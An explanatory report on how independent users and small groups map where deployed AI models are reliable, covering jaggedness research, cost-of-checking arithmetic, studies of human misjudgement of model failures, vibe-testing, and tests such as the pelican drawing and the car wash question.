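# How independent users and small groups map where a deployed AI model is reliable and where its answers need checking

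## What is a reliability map, and who makes one?

A reliability map is a published record of how far people can use an AI model's answers as they stand, task by task, and where they need to check them. The maps in question cover general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which companies offer for many kinds of task and did not build for any one. Independent users and small groups draw up such records because success at one task is a poor guide to success at the next. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, a technical report that Google's AI laboratory DeepMind published on 24 November, give a plain case. AI models have lately helped to make formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a long-open question in the mathematics of fluids. Yet when the question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no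 steam rising from them, several models from more than one company get it wrong. (The answer is four.)

Unevenness across tasks that people would expect to be equally hard is usually called jaggedness. People are uneven too, but in familiar ways. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell observes that one human skill often predicts similar skills, but that this inference fails for AI. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) builds the human comparison into its definition. It measures how far a model is from the human average on each task as z = (x − μ)/σ, where x is the model's score and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of human scores. The "jaggedness index" is the standard deviation of these z's after extreme values are capped. A model that fell short of people by the same margin on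 every task would score zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model, had a z of 1.99 on a mathematics competition and −1.02 on a set of visual puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.91. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that two tasks are only enough for an illustration. A single index also hides the results for individual tasks, such as the −1.02 that someone with a visual puzzle to solve would need.

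An average score can also hide failures on easy cases if the test rarely includes them. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model from scratch on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. After training on a million worked solutions, the model solved 99.9% of 3,000 newly scrambled boards. Bhatia then gave it a board one slide away from finished. It made a few wrong moves, assigning the first ones a probability above 97%, and lost by trying to shift a tile that could not move. Random scrambling hardly ever produces such an easy board. Boards within twenty moves of the solution turn up about once in three million, so the test had almost no chance of including one and revealing the fault. Deployed chatbots are vastly larger and learn from far more varied material, but their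 average scores also reflect only the mix of cases tested.

### Can do it, and does it every time

From here on, capability means what a model can do at least sometimes under good conditions, and reliability means how often it gets a given kind of task right under ordinary conditions of use. Kelly and colleagues measured both by writing 544 elementary questions, in 136 families of four close variants, and putting them to 18 models several times each. On a single try, the best five models got 96% to 98% of the questions right. With retries allowed, they solved every family. When a family counted only if the model answered all four variants correctly on every try, those five averaged 85.8%. The weakest of the wider set of models charted in their report scored 18.6%.

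These percentages are not error rates for everyday use. The exam includes a seed question only if at least one of five models on a trial panel missed it at least once in four tries, so it overrepresents questions that models are known to miss. The pattern of the misses is more informative than their number. A model that is right 97% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would get sixteen answers in a row right (four variants, four tries each) only about 61% of the time (0.97^16 ≈ 0.61). The leading models did much better than that, which suggests that their errors cluster in particular families of questions. This clustering makes a map useful, because if errors were spread evenly over all tasks, a user could learn nothing beyond the overall error rate.

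Going by the counts that Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, but 58% of the questions came with pictures. The errors are therefore less concentrated in visual perception than the 73% alone suggests.

"Ordinary conditions of use" also differ from one person to another. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, takes this point from traditional software engineering, where two people can run the same program and only one of them repeatedly hits its bug. Engineers describe each person's use by an operational profile, which records what demands come up and how often. Zhao cites a test in which the older model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. A user whose work is 90% the first kind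 and 10% the second should expect about 87% of answers to be right, and a user with the opposite mix about 59%. Neither figure is the model's "true" reliability. Zhao has not yet validated the full method he proposes, but this part of the argument needs little more than arithmetic. It is the best reason for a map to report tasks separately and let readers weight the results by their own mix of work.

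### What one entry has to hold

The entry below is invented, model included. A bookkeeper at a housing co-operative wants to know whether a chatbot can take over some copying.

| Part of the entry | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Task | Copy the amount due and the payment date from a one-page electricity bill (PDF, in English) into a table row |
| Model version and settings | "Model X 3.2", paid web version, default settings, no web search, a new conversation for each try; exact prompt attached |
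| Attempts | All 40 bills received so far this year, three tries each: 120 attempts |
| Result | 117 of 120 right. Bills without a credit from an earlier month: 108 of 108. Bills with one: 9 of 12 |
| Who judged, and how | The bookkeeper, against the ledger of payments already made; a try fails if either field is wrong; a colleague rechecked every mismatch |
| Date | 12 November 2026 |
| Advice | No credit on the bill: spot-check one in twenty. Credit on the bill: check every time |

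The overall score is 97.5%, and a reader who saw only that would probably spot-check everything and eventually pay a wrong amount. The entry is useful because it splits the task where the errors fall. Researchers in other fields have reached the same view. A review of 49 studies recommended reliability profiles over single summary figures. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), a later study of AI marking of handwritten university exams, follows that recommendation by breaking its measures down by question type where relevant.

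People most often leave the version line incomplete. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 systems for reporting faults in AI products. Developers told the researchers that a usable report needs the model, its version, the access channel (website, programming interface or another company's product) and the user's location, yet most of the forms collect only the model's name. The same name can cover several versions and modes, and a finding about one may not hold for another. The prompt belongs in the record for a similar reason. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changing the prompt's format but not its meaning shifted the accuracy of one older model, LLaMA-2-13B, by up to 76 percentage points.

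The number of attempts is needed to turn a count of successes into a rate, but repeated attempts at the same item add less information than attempts at different ones. The bookkeeper's 108 error-free attempts came from only 36 bills, each used three times. That is one reason the advice is to spot-check the model's work rather than use it as is. The other is that a wrong payment costs money. For a task where a mistake does no harm, the same result could justify using the work as is.

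Judging the answers is often harder than it looks. The bookkeeper had a ledger to compare against, but someone who tests summaries or legal answers has to decide what counts as right, and may decide badly. Zhao describes a study by Zhou and colleagues in which participants overlooked some of the models' errors, particularly on difficult questions. A second model can do the marking instead, but it will wrongly accept some answers and wrongly reject others. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) treats these as two error rates that must be estimated separately, and holds that a reliability figure is only as good as the reference answers and inputs behind it.

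The date is there because companies change models, sometimes without changing the name. Zhao cites Chen and colleagues, who measured substantial differences in behaviour between versions of ChatGPT only months apart.

### Who does the testing

First-party evaluation is when a developer tests its own model. Second-party evaluation is done by someone the developer contracts, and third-party evaluation by someone independent of the developer. Almost all the people this report follows are third-party evaluators. The boundaries can blur. DeepMind's exam is first-party evaluation when it covers Google's models, but when it covers models from OpenAI and Anthropic, DeepMind is both independent of the developer and a competitor.

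Outsiders are needed mainly because, as Longpre and colleagues point out, developers cannot find every serious flaw themselves, especially once people use a model in ways nobody foresaw during development. For example, few developers have access to a co-operative's electricity bills. Morris and colleagues add that users may experience different strengths and weaknesses from those that standard tests show, either because users struggle to get the best out of the model or because the tests leave out the work they do.

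Reliability mapping is similar to three established kinds of testing. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which people use to compare models. Red-teaming is a search for inputs that make a model behave harmfully or break its rules. In an audit, someone accountable for the verdict examines a system against stated criteria. A reliability map can borrow tasks from a benchmark or a method from an audit, but it has the more modest purpose of helping a person decide which answers to check.

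The makers range from single people to large communities:

- Individual users test models on their own work and publish what they find. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), for example, judged that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems and has great trouble working out what the user wanted. That is an impression without counts, so it tells other users where to test and cannot yet tell them how often to check.
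- Groups that pool reports collect cases from many people. The AI Incident Database, one of the registers in Longpre and colleagues' survey, accepts reports about any company's system.
- Specialist bodies test models on the tasks of their own profession, where they can tell a sound answer from one that merely reads well.
- Online communities with a shared public record log attempts, failures included, where anyone can inspect and correct them.

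These groups and the laboratories learn from each other. Kelly and colleagues started their exam from widely shared posts on X and Reddit in which users showed new models making elementary mistakes.

### An ancestor: "Beat the Machine"

Paying the public to find a model's blind spots is older than chatbots. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) studied classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. One flagged web pages with hate speech and another flagged adult content, so that advertisers could avoid both. Fewer than one page in a thousand contained hate speech, so even if the classifier was right 95% of the time on both hateful and other pages, a person would have to inspect about 20,000 random pages to find one hateful page it had missed. The common shortcut is to inspect the cases where the classifier is unsure. This finds its "known unknowns" but misses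 its "unknown unknowns", the cases it gets wrong with full confidence.

The researchers therefore asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to submit pages that the classifier would get wrong. In the first version, workers waited minutes or hours to learn whether they had succeeded. The second version showed the classifier's result immediately, but workers sent in harmless pages that had been wrongly flagged, which were much easier to find, and some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The final version kept the immediate result, set separate tasks for finding harmless pages that were flagged and harmful pages that were missed, and paid a bonus of up to 50 cents a page based on how confident the classifier was in its wrong answer. Separate human judges decided whether each page was really an error.

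For comparison, people inspected random samples spread across the classifier's confidence levels, a method that already finds more errors than plain random sampling. They found errors in 9% of the hate-speech cases, compared with 27% of the pages that workers submitted. For adult content, the figures were 16% and over 25%. The classifier had been completely confident on a quarter of the errors that workers found. A new model trained on the workers' finds learned to sort them fairly well, which means they shared patterns that the original classifier had missed. That model did little to correct the errors from the random samples, and a model trained on those errors did little to correct the ones that workers found, so the two methods were finding different kinds of errors.

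Later projects applied the idea to different targets. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (2021) invited the public to search existing image collections for examples that models get confidently wrong. DeepMind's exam came with a contest, open until 15 December 2026. According to Rojas, the contest offers $50,000 in merchandise for everyday questions that current models still get wrong.

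The 27% is the share of submitted pages that fooled the classifier. Workers had good reason to submit only pages they thought would fool it, so the figure doesn't measure how often the classifier failed in service. Zhao distinguishes debug testing, which looks for faults, from acceptance testing, which estimates how often failures will occur in use. He illustrates the difference with Adams's study of IBM software, which found that about a third of the observed faults were so rare that each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Repairing a hundred of these faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, a tenth of the 0.2 prevented by repairing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

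## Can people tell for themselves where a model will fail?

Someone who uses a chatbot at work decides many times a day whether to check an answer or use it as it is. Checking is worthwhile when p × c > k, where p is the chance of an error, c is the harm the error would do, and k is the effort of checking, with harm and effort measured in the same units. Equivalently, checking is worthwhile when the chance of an error is greater than k/c.

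Suppose an undetected error wastes 60 minutes of a user's time, and a check takes 5 minutes and catches every error. Checking then saves time on any kind of task where the model fails more than 5/60, or 8.3%, of the time. Suppose also that the user has two equally common kinds of task, and the model fails on 2% of the first and 30% of the second. A user who knows only the average error rate, 16%, will check everything, because that takes 5 minutes a task, while checking nothing wastes an average of 0.16 × 60 = 9.6 minutes. A user who knows both rates will check only the second kind and lose an average of 3.1 minutes a task: 2.5 to checks and 0.6 to undetected errors on the first kind.

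Few checks catch every error. If a check catches a share d of the errors, it is worth doing when p × d × c > k, and each error it misses still takes up 60 minutes.

| Minutes lost per task | Check catches all errors | Catches 80% | Catches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 9.6 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Check everything | 5.0 | 6.9 | 9.8 |
| Check only the kind that fails 30% of the time | 3.1 | 4.9 | 7.6 |
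| Check only the kind that fails 2% of the time | 11.5 | 11.6 | 11.8 |

When checks catch half the errors, a user who knows only the average error rate does best not to check at all, although nearly one in three answers of the harder kind is wrong. A user who knows the rate for each kind still saves time by checking the harder one. If checks catch less than about 28% of errors, even checking the harder kind takes more time than it saves, and the user needs a better check or another way to do the work. Repairs and false alarms also shift the threshold, the error rate above which checking saves time. If fixing a caught error takes 10 minutes, catching it saves 50 minutes instead of 60, and the threshold with a perfect check rises from 8.3% to 10%.

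The bottom row of the table is for a user who mistakes the risky tasks for the safe ones and vice versa. With a perfect check, this user loses 11.5 minutes a task, more than someone who never checks. It therefore matters a good deal whether people can guess correctly which tasks are risky.

### What it is worth to see the gaps

Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, builds a general theory of this problem in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026). He treats jaggedness as a shortage of information, in which users see a model's overall quality but not its reliability on the task in front of them.

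In his model, all possible tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. Each task has a correct answer, which is a number, and the correct answers wander at random along the line (a path that mathematicians call Brownian motion), so nearby tasks tend to have similar answers. The AI knows the right answer at scattered points. For a task x between two known points a and b, it makes the best guess it can, which is to draw a straight line between the two known answers. Its expected squared error is then

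σ²(x) = (x − a)(b − x)/(b − a).

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. Averaged over a gap of length X, it comes to X/6.

Long gaps contribute disproportionately to the expected error because more tasks fall into them. Gans illustrates this with a bridge that has alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge covers 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span weighted by distance walked is 6.8 metres. If the known points are scattered at random with density λ, the average gap is 1/λ, but the gap containing a task averages 2/λ. The expected error is therefore 1/(3λ), twice what one would calculate from the average gap.

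A user who relies on the AI for task x gains 1 − σ²(x)/q, and one who does without it gains nothing. Here q is the user's tolerance for error, which is high when mistakes do little harm or are easy to spot. Users who cannot see σ² must use the AI for every task or for none. They use it if R ≥ 1, where Gans defines R as 3λq, and their average gain is then 1 − 1/R. Users who can see σ² rely on the AI only for tasks where σ²(x) ≤ q, so they gain something however poor the AI is on average. At R = 1, users who cannot see σ² just break even. By Gans's formulas, those who can see it rely on the AI for about 61% of tasks and gain about 0.34 on average, on a scale where a faultless AI would give a gain of 1.

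The advantage of seeing σ² shrinks as R grows, so a reliability map is most useful where mistakes are serious or the AI knows little. In this theory, better models are still uneven. Doubling λ halves the expected error on average, but the typical task still falls in a gap twice the average length.

Since nobody can see σ² directly, Gans asks how quickly a user could learn it by testing. He assumes that the user expects similar tasks to be similarly reliable, gets a noisy reading from each test, and always tests the task they are least sure about. After t tests, the largest remaining uncertainty is at most of the order of s²γ/t, where s² is the noise in each test and γ is the most that t tests could reveal about the whole map. γ grows slowly when tasks differ in only a few respects and fast when they differ in many. Under one standard assumption about how smoothly reliability varies (a Matérn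 kernel with smoothness 3/2), and ignoring slow-growing factors, cutting this bound to a tenth takes about 22 times as many tests if tasks differ in one respect and 1,000 times as many if they differ in six. A person can learn the map alone if they only copy figures from one layout of electricity bill, but probably not if they ask a chatbot about whatever comes up.

Users may also never discover that a new version of the AI handles a kind of task well if they have learned not to use the AI for it. Gans derives this result by assuming that updates never make an AI worse at anything. Real updates may make it worse at some tasks, and a user who trusts an old map may just as easily keep relying on the AI for those.

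The theory makes other assumptions that matter. Real tasks differ in many ways at once, and their answers often aren't numbers. Users also don't draw their tasks evenly from everything that could be asked, and someone whose work falls mostly where the AI knows a lot will meet fewer long gaps than the theory predicts. Gans says he chose the set-up because the mathematics is tractable. The exact doubling depends on that set-up, but the case for seeing local reliability before deciding holds without it, as the two-task example shows using only arithmetic.

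### Measuring unevenness

Users cannot look up Gans's σ², but researchers could measure what Morris and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, call a jaggedness profile, the task-by-task comparison with people that underlies the jaggedness index. Someone has to choose the tasks first, and Morris and colleagues offer three ways to do it. A list of cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning, is short and has a basis in psychology, but a strong score for "reasoning" may be a poor guide to practical work. A list of practical skills is easier for users to interpret but much harder to keep to a sensible length. One existing catalogue of work activities has 232 entries, and another, of skills, has about 14,000. The third option is to choose tasks based on what people use models for, but this changes over time and is known only after they have used them.

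Comparing a model with people can mislead a user who is deciding which answers to check. On the mathematics competition in the example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 out of 15, roughly in the top 3% of human contestants, but 12% of its answers were wrong, above the 8.3% threshold in the earlier calculation. Gemini 3 Pro scored 14.25, an error rate of 5%, so under the same assumptions a user could leave its answers unchecked. The newer model's jaggedness index fell mainly because its score on visual puzzles rose from below the human average to above it, though it still got a quarter of those puzzles wrong.

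Morris and colleagues also distinguish benchmarked jaggedness, the unevenness in a model's performance on standard tests, from perceived jaggedness, the unevenness people encounter with their own prompts, tools and mix of tasks. They suggest measuring both and comparing the profiles, but they have not measured perceived jaggedness, which would require results from users' own tests.

### What people conclude from one answer

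Without a map, people judge a model by what they have seen it do. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people use that experience to predict how a model will do on new questions. Participants recruited online read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question, and could change their estimate. The researchers didn't name the model. They collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks, which ranged from academic subjects and law to reasoning puzzles.

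For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the first answer did not change what people expected of the second. The researchers therefore concentrated on pairs that were likely to change people's expectations, and trained a small language model, BERT, to predict when this would happen. BERT scored 0.81, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, so people's generalisations follow a pattern. A method based only on whether the first answer was right scored 0.60. BERT also predicted that wrong answers would change people's expectations more often than right ones (46% against 32%).

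Models do not always fail where this pattern would lead people to expect. Llama-2 70B, one of the models tested, correctly tracked which players had swapped positions in a football team. People who saw this became more confident that it would solve a puzzle worded almost identically, but it got that puzzle wrong. It also solved an economics problem about saving and spending but failed at plain arithmetic.

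Vafa and colleagues show that people can get worse results from a better model. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not simpler single-variable calculus. B is at least as good as A on every question. Someone who tries A soon learns to give it only arithmetic, and all the answers are right. Someone who sees B solve a multivariable problem may give it all three kinds of problem, and if the three are equally common, a third of the answers will be wrong.

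It is less certain whether this happens with real models. Vafa and colleagues used BERT's predictions to stand in for people's beliefs and compared them with the actual answers of eight models. For users willing to rely on a model when they think it more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 matched expectations best, scoring 0.569 against 0.466 for the weakest model. For users who demand 99% confidence, GPT-4 came last, scoring 0.379 against 0.392 for the best model. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence where mistakes do the most harm. The evidence for that is weak, because a difference of 0.013 is small for a sample of 500 question pairs, and GPT-4 was still ahead at a threshold of 90%, close to the 91.7% confidence at which the user in the earlier example would stop checking. All eight models are also old, and people may have learned something about chatbots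 since.

Other experiments suggest why people misjudge where a model will fail. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI that is strong in one ability to be strong in others, and keep expecting this after seeing evidence against it. Dreyfuss and Raux's *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found that people judge how hard a task is for a language model by how hard it is for humans. Both habits work fairly well with colleagues, since someone who can do multivariable calculus can nearly always do single-variable calculus.

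### Do errors on easy tasks put people off?

If people judge a model by human standards, a mistake on an easy task should alarm them more than one on a hard task. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment that tested this with 577 American adults. The task was to turn a sketch of a diagram into a finished one by describing it to an AI tool. Each participant first watched ten attempts, of which one, three or five failed. The failures were on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others. Participants then saw a summary of the overall result, including the percentage of errors.

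Next, participants bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, which would earn them 50 cents for each success. The computer drew a random price, and participants who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding exactly what the chance is worth to them.

As expected, more errors led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Participants who had seen failures on easy diagrams bid only about a cent less than those who had seen failures on hard ones, a difference that could well be chance (p = 0.16). The study was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a difference of about 5 cents, so a big effect is unlikely, but a small one remains possible. In an unplanned follow-up analysis, people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI bid less after five errors on easy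 diagrams than after five on hard ones.

Participants evidently used the error rate they had been shown, but much less than they could have. Someone who took the observed rates at face value and cared only about average winnings would bid 45, 35 and 25 cents as the error rate rose, a fall of 20 cents. Actual bids were lower throughout and fell by only 6 cents, from 27 after one error to 21 after five. Participants had to write their own descriptions of the new diagrams, so they had reason to expect less success than they had watched. But if they had discounted for that by a constant proportion, their bids would have dropped to 15 cents after five errors.

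*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) found that people did judge an AI more harshly for errors on easy cases. Its ratings dropped by about 30 points when it missed people who were barely visible near a railway line, and by about 12 more when the people were easy to see. One possible reason for the different result is that these participants gave ratings and did not stake money. Anthis and colleagues saw a hint of the same split between stated views and bids. Errors on easy diagrams lowered what participants said they expected from AI by a small but statistically significant amount, without clearly lowering their bids.

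Neither result settles whether people learn to rely on the tool selectively, which is the skill they need to decide which answers to check. Anthis and colleagues compared average bids over eight new diagrams, some simple and some complex. A participant who had noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams should have bid less on those and more on the rest, but the averages don't show whether anyone did.

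### The consultants

The best-known field study, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), used GPT-4, which newer models have since overtaken. It randomly assigned Boston Consulting Group consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after an overview of how to write prompts for it. There were 758 consultants, according to the summary in Business Data Solutions' *Dell'Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026). Some of them worked on designing and launching a product, which suited GPT-4. Those with the AI completed 12.2% more of the subtasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality than those without it.

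The others had to solve a business case that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. Reaching the right recommendation required combining a spreadsheet with interview notes. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% got it right, compared with 70.6% and 60.0% in the two groups with AI.

The group that had received the overview did worse than the group with GPT-4 alone. MIT Sloan's account gives a drop of 13 percentage points for GPT-4 alone and 24 for GPT-4 with the overview, so the 60.0% belongs to the group with the overview. In the same account, Dell'Acqua says the results with AI were poor because people would "kind of switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends".

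The evidence that the overview did extra harm is limited. If the six groups were about equal in size, each had some 126 people, and the difference between the two AI groups is a little under two standard errors. The drop from working without AI to working with it is much better established. The result also comes from a single case, which was designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong, and the overview taught people how to prompt GPT-4, not which tasks it fails at. Still, the result suggests that teaching people to use a tool does not automatically improve their judgement about when to use it, and the teaching may even have made these consultants more trusting.

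### Is a published map enough?

People need to know where a model is reliable, because they expect its abilities to go together when they don't, and two tasks that look alike may need different treatment. But none of these experiments gave participants a reliability map, so it is still unknown whether one would improve their decisions. Anthis and colleagues propose an experiment that would come close to testing this, in which some participants are told explicitly about the tool's pattern of errors. Morris and colleagues expect profiles to help users, but concede that profiles might confuse them instead.

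Participants in the diagram experiment had just read the tool's error percentage, but they adjusted their bids by less than a third of the amount they should have. If readers of a map respond as weakly, many will go on using answers marked for checking. In the two-task example, suppose a reader leaves the safe tasks unchecked, as advised, but checks only half of the risky ones. That reader loses an average of 6.35 minutes a task, compared with 5 for someone without the map who checks everything. With these figures, the map saves time only for readers who check more than about 71% of the risky tasks. This is a reason to attach a plain instruction to each entry, such as "check every time", instead of leaving readers to work out what to do about a 30% failure rate.

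Users also have to be able to see the boundary between safe and risky tasks. Anthis and colleagues suggest that reliance depends partly on how clearly people perceive where a tool works. People rely on a calculator without hesitation because they know what it can and can't do. If a model makes errors on bills that carry a credit from an earlier month, a bookkeeper can see which bills to check. If the errors came instead from some invisible feature of the PDF file, an equally accurate record of where the model fails would be of little use, and it would make sense to check every bill.

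Readers could also assume that an entry marked safe covers similar tasks that nobody has tested, just as the participants who saw Llama-2 solve one football puzzle expected it to solve the next. A careful map-maker therefore tests the tasks most similar to each safe one and publishes any failures beside it. If the safe task involves a one-page electricity bill, for example, the map-maker would also test a gas bill and a two-page bill.

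## How do individual users test a model on their own work?

Many people judge a new model by giving it a few tasks from their own work and seeing whether they like the results, a habit known as vibe-testing. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues studied it in *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), using a survey and a collection of published comparisons.

The 51 survey volunteers responded to posts on X and Reddit. Almost all had a technical background and 92% used AI tools every day, so they were enthusiasts rather than typical users. Most (82%) had vibe-tested a model. Among those who answered the question, 86% had at some point used a model that felt much better or worse than its benchmark scores suggested, but a single such model in years of use was enough for a yes. When the researchers asked how closely impressions and published scores generally agree, half the answers were 5 or 6 on a scale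 from 1 to 7.

About three-quarters of respondents tried tasks from their own work, 65% compared models side by side, and about 45% gave deliberately vague instructions to see how the model responded. Only 39% ran the same prompt more than once to check whether the answers were consistent. Someone who tries each prompt once learns something about a model's capability but very little about its reliability. When judging an answer, 92% of respondents cared about correctness, 59% about clarity and 41% about fit with their own way of working.

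The published comparisons were 20 YouTube reviews, 10 Reddit threads and 10 blog posts or news articles. Each named a model, described at least one concrete test and gave a subjective verdict. The researchers used two language models, which they had chosen by vibe-testing, to pick out the individual tests, and then checked the results. Because they selected the 40 reports for variety, the collection shows what kinds of test people run but not how common each kind is.

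Itzhak and colleagues define vibe-testing as testing in which users personalize both what they ask and how they judge the answer. Users vary how hard the task is, how much the prompt leaves unsaid, how strict the format is, and whether they paste in a document to work from. They may judge the answer by its tone, how tiring it is to read, or whether they can use it without rewriting it. In one comparison on the website Tom's Guide, the reviewer asked two models to explain a concept to a non-technical audience in terms of cooking, and praised one answer as intuitive and the other as methodical. Another reader could run the same prompt and prefer the other model, even if both explanations were correct.

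### When the prompt fits the user

Itzhak and colleagues automated this personal element to see how much it matters. A language model first turns a short self-description into a profile. For example, the profile for their beginner describes an undergraduate with limited Python skills who needs clear, well-explained code. It weights clarity at 5 out of 5 and fit with the user's workflow at 2.

Next, a language model rewrites benchmark problems as that person might phrase them. One original problem is to write a Python function that checks whether two numbers differ in exactly one bit. In the beginner's version, the user mentions learning Python for a statistics course and asks for plain code, an explanation before each block and a few small experiments to try afterwards. In the advanced developer's version, the user asks for the finished function and a very brief note on how it works.

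Two models then answer, and automatic tests check their code. If only one model's code passes, that model wins. Otherwise, language models act as judges and compare the answers on seven qualities from the user's standpoint. They do this twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. Their verdicts are then combined using the profile's weights.

The main comparison was between GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025, and GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model that anyone can download. The table shows GPT-5.1's win rate on 100 short programming problems. The neutral rewording added nothing about the user.

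| User profile | Original prompts | Neutral rewording | Personalised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner student | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| Intermediate learner | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| AI researcher | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Advanced developer | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.58 |

For the beginner, the smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, won nearly every comparison until the prompts described the beginner's needs, and then GPT-5.1 won most of them. Itzhak and colleagues noticed that GPT-5.1 tended to give concise solutions while GPT-OSS-20B wrote long, tutor-like answers, which probably explains the change. On the original prompts, the judges applied a beginner's criteria to answers that neither model had written for a beginner. Once the prompt asked for explanations, GPT-5.1 supplied them too. Adding one to three words, such as "simple", raised GPT-5.1's win rate for the beginner to 0.16. Some of the differences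 users see between models are therefore differences in default behavior, which users can often remove by stating what they want.

The size of the reversal depends on the set-up. On a second set of problems, GPT-5.1's rate for the beginner rose from 0.03 to 0.60. When a different model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the personalised prompts and GPT-5.1 was not among the judges, GPT-5.1's rate rose from 0.04 to 0.40, but GPT-OSS-20B stayed ahead.

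The judging is the weakest part of the evidence. Six graduate students repeated a small sample of the comparisons. On original prompts, they agreed with one another 94% of the time and with the language models used as judges 89% of the time. On personalised prompts, these figures fell to 40% and 50%. This leaves the 0.77 without support from human readers, and real beginners might prefer different answers from the ones the judges chose. The result doesn't show that the judges were wrong, because the sample had only eight personalised comparisons and several students admitted to skimming the longer answers.

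A preferred answer is also not necessarily more correct. In a further analysis, Itzhak and colleagues counted every problem that both models had solved as a tie. For the beginner's original prompts, 94% of comparisons were then ties, so GPT-5.1's win rate of 0.03 almost entirely reflected presentation. That rate is almost no help in deciding which answers to check. The experiment covered only coding requests with no follow-up conversation, where automatic tests can show whether an answer is correct. Without such tests, a user can easily mistake a well-presented answer for a right one. It is safer to record separately whether each answer is right and whether it suits the user.

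### Private test prompts

A user who improvises new prompts for every model can't tell whether a better result comes from the model or from an easier test. About half of the survey respondents improvised, and only 10% had a consistent set of prompts. About 18% had a "golden prompt", a single test they always use to judge a new model quickly. Reusing a prompt helps because the user already knows what a good answer looks like and which mistakes earlier models made.

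A test loses value if developers train their models on it, so there is a reason to keep it private. Forty-nine percent of the respondents did not let the researchers publish their prompts, even anonymously. However, readers of a reliability map need the exact prompt to repeat the test. Even an unpublished prompt is not fully private, because anyone who tests a hosted model sends the prompt to the company that runs it.

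Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about new models, has both public and secret tests. His well-known public test asks for a picture of a pelican riding a bicycle, written as SVG, a format that describes an image in code. When Qwen3.6-35B-A3B drew a better pelican than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, he felt a "little glint of suspicion" that the test had ended up in the training data. So he used up one of his secret backups, a flamingo riding a unicycle, and published the results. He did not think Qwen's makers had cheated.

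Willison later described a more systematic check by a tester named Dylan, who combined eight animals with six vehicles and gave the resulting 48 prompts to seven models three times each, for a total of 1,008 drawings. If a company had trained its model on the famous prompt, the model should draw a pelican on a bicycle better than its other drawings of pelicans and bicycles would suggest. Dylan found no evidence of this, though GLM-5.2 came closest to showing it. The check would probably miss a small effect, because it used only three drawings per combination and relied partly on language models to judge them. It would also miss training on animals and vehicles of every kind. Still, a prompt can apparently become famous without being obviously spoiled as a test, perhaps because a drawing has no single right answer to memorise.

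### The car wash question

A question with a one-word answer is easier to memorise. One such question, which spread around the world in February 2026, asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash your car. The answer is to drive, because the car must be there. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) traces the question to a Mastodon user named Kevin, who tried it on four chatbots and found that all of them told him to walk.

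People who repeated the test got conflicting results. *洗車場距離50公尺「開車去還走路去」？* (柯, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a local influencer who got "walk" from ChatGPT and "drive" from Gemini. In an Instagram video with over two million views, described by Naaz in *Claude beats ChatGPT, Gemini with logical solution to real-life problem*, Gemini recommended walking and only Claude recommended driving. The video put the car wash 100 metres away, and neither account gives the models' versions, so the difference could come from the wording, the version or chance.

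Wunderlich ran the most thorough test and reported it in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, written for Opper, a company that runs a gateway to many models. He asked each model the car wash question with no other instructions and made it choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single try, 11 of the 53 models were right. He then asked each model ten more times. Five were right every time, 15 were right some of the time and 33 never were.

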